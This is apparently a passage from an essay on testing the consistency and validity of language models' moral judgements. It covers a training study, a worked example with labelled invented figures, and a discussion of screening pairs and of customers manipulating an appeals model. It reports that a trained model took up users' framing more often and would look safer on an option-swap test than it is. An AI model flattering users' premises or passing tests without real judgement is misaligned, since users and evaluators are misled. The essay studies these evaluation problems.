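Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight lengths. $A_i$ compares an answer's reward with the average of the other seven. Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It did this only for the visible answer, not the reasoning before it.

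The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on a hard dilemma when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator in both accounts of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

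The first row is their measure of consistency, and the other three measure what they call validity. The model also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and its replies to people seeking advice became much more direct. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the nearest available premise, usually the one the user supplied.

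They repeated the training with invented dilemmas in place of the literary ones, and again with the pressure applied to the reasoning as well. Both versions were about as consistent as the main one, but sided with both narrators 4 to 5 points more often. The gain in consistency didn't extend to the closely related task of judging which of two human-written arguments was better. Swapping the arguments changed the trained model's preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

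The evidence that judgement failed to improve is stronger than the evidence that it got worse. Siding with both narrators can be reasonable if each leaves things out. Choosing the moral of a fable tests whether a model can identify the intended lesson, which is only part of judging conduct. The model scored whether its own replies accepted the user's framing, and put the rate before training at 5.2%. A larger model that scored the same replies put it at 54.3%, though it also found a rise after training. The researchers trained one small model and ran each version of the training only once.

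The fall from 14.3% to 6.6% may not be entirely due to reduced sensitivity to option order, either. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model that had simply become more confident in its answers would flip less often by chance. Repeating the prompts without swapping the options would have measured these chance flips separately.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A benchmark contains 1,000 everyday quarrels, each with a second version written by a paraphrasing program. The designers count any change of verdict between the two versions as a fault. Model A changes its usual verdict on 90 pairs and Model B on 210, so A scores as far more consistent.

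A second team screens the pairs. In 600 of them, readers draw the same relevant conclusions from both versions. In another 250, the program dropped or added a fact that should reverse the verdict on any serious view, for example that Tom's sister had told him to keep the money. The remaining 150 contain weak hints or differences that moral theories disagree about. The team also collects new answers to the unedited versions of the 600 equivalent pairs, to see how often the usual verdict changes by chance. It gives both models 200 clear cases as well.

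| Measure (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 pairs: changed verdict | 90 (9%) | 210 (21%) |
| 600 equivalent pairs: changed verdict | 54 (9%) | 12 (2%) |
| The same 600, unedited version repeated: changed verdict | 24 (4%) | 6 (1%) |
| 250 pairs with a decisive difference: changed as predicted | 11 (4%) | 166 (66%) |
| 250 pairs with a decisive difference: changed the other way | 9 (4%) | 4 (2%) |
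| 150 disputed pairs: changed verdict | 16 (11%) | 28 (19%) |
| 200 clear cases: declined to choose | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) |

Model B is the better judge. When the wording changed but the facts did not, its verdicts changed on only 2% of pairs, which could be chance because they also changed on 1% of repeated prompts. When a decisive fact changed, it changed two thirds of its verdicts. Model A changed its verdict on about 9% of pairs whatever the edit did, and when a decisive fact changed, its verdict was almost as likely to move in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its good score on the original benchmark came mostly from not responding to changes in 250 of the stories.

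Model B still missed the decisive difference in about a third of those pairs. It also did not choose an option in a few clear cases. A single combined score would hide both weaknesses, and its value would depend on how many pairs of each kind the team included.

### Who checks the checkers?

The procedure relies on people who can tell what a story conveys and which differences matter, which is close to the skill the test is supposed to measure. Kilov and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem when a language model does the checking, and compare it to students marking each other's homework. Gardner and colleagues similarly argue that a program that can reliably edit an item so that the right answer changes can usually do the task already.

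Using people as readers reduces the problem, because most of the work doesn't take moral skill. A reader can say whether Tom's sister still expects the money without having a view about debt. The tester does need moral judgement to sort the differences, but she can do that openly, with a panel that includes people who disagree. The model under test should not screen its own pairs, because a model that misses a hint would also fail to report it. Its account of what each version conveys is still useful for working out why its verdict changed.

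Screening takes a lot of work, however. Gardner and colleagues found that one person could produce a contrast set of roughly 1,000 items in about a week. If 120 people read each version of 1,000 moral pairs, at a minute per reading, screening takes 4,000 hours. Most testers will have to settle for fewer pairs or a looser tolerance.

### What if people disagree about relevance?

Sorting the pairs may just move the dispute, since the tester's own moral views decide which flips count as faults, but she can at least show how much the result depends on those views. In the worked example, suppose some of the 250 "decisive" pairs were really equivalent, and each model changed its verdict on those as often as on the rest. If both kinds of mistake count equally, Model A would score better only if the team had misclassified more than about 160 of the 250. Readers who disagree about a handful of pairs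 can therefore still agree on how the models compare.

Disputed features such as kinship need a different test. An impartialist and a defender of partiality disagree about whether Marta's verdict should change when the stranger becomes her brother, but they can agree that a model should not count kinship in a sister's favour and ignore it when a brother does the same thing. So the tester can make the same edit in many similar stories and check whether some stable rule explains the model's verdicts. This tests whether the model treats like cases alike, and the tester doesn't have to decide which rule is right.

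### When strict invariance is the right demand

Some uses of a model may call for strict invariance even where a detail is real evidence. Suppose a company uses a model to decide appeals from suspended customers, and the model is more lenient when a customer expresses remorse. At first, these expressions may help predict who is likely to offend again. Once customers learn that expressing remorse works, those who know will all do it, and only those who don't know will lose out. The company may reasonably decide that unverifiable expressions of remorse should never affect an appeal, and accept some loss of accuracy.

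A company's rule that its model should ignore remorse is a policy decision, and the test should record it as one. A model that responds to remorse has broken that rule, but it hasn't necessarily judged badly. The same model might be right to consider remorse when someone asks it how to respond to an apology.

A test for manipulation also has to use the changes a manipulator would make. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their trained model would look safer on a test that reversed the options, even though it accepted users' framing more often. Customers who want a favourable ruling usually can't reorder the model's options, but they can describe their own conduct in flattering terms. The company should therefore have people write the most favourable honest account they can of the same suspension, and compare the model's ruling on that account with its ruling on a plain one.
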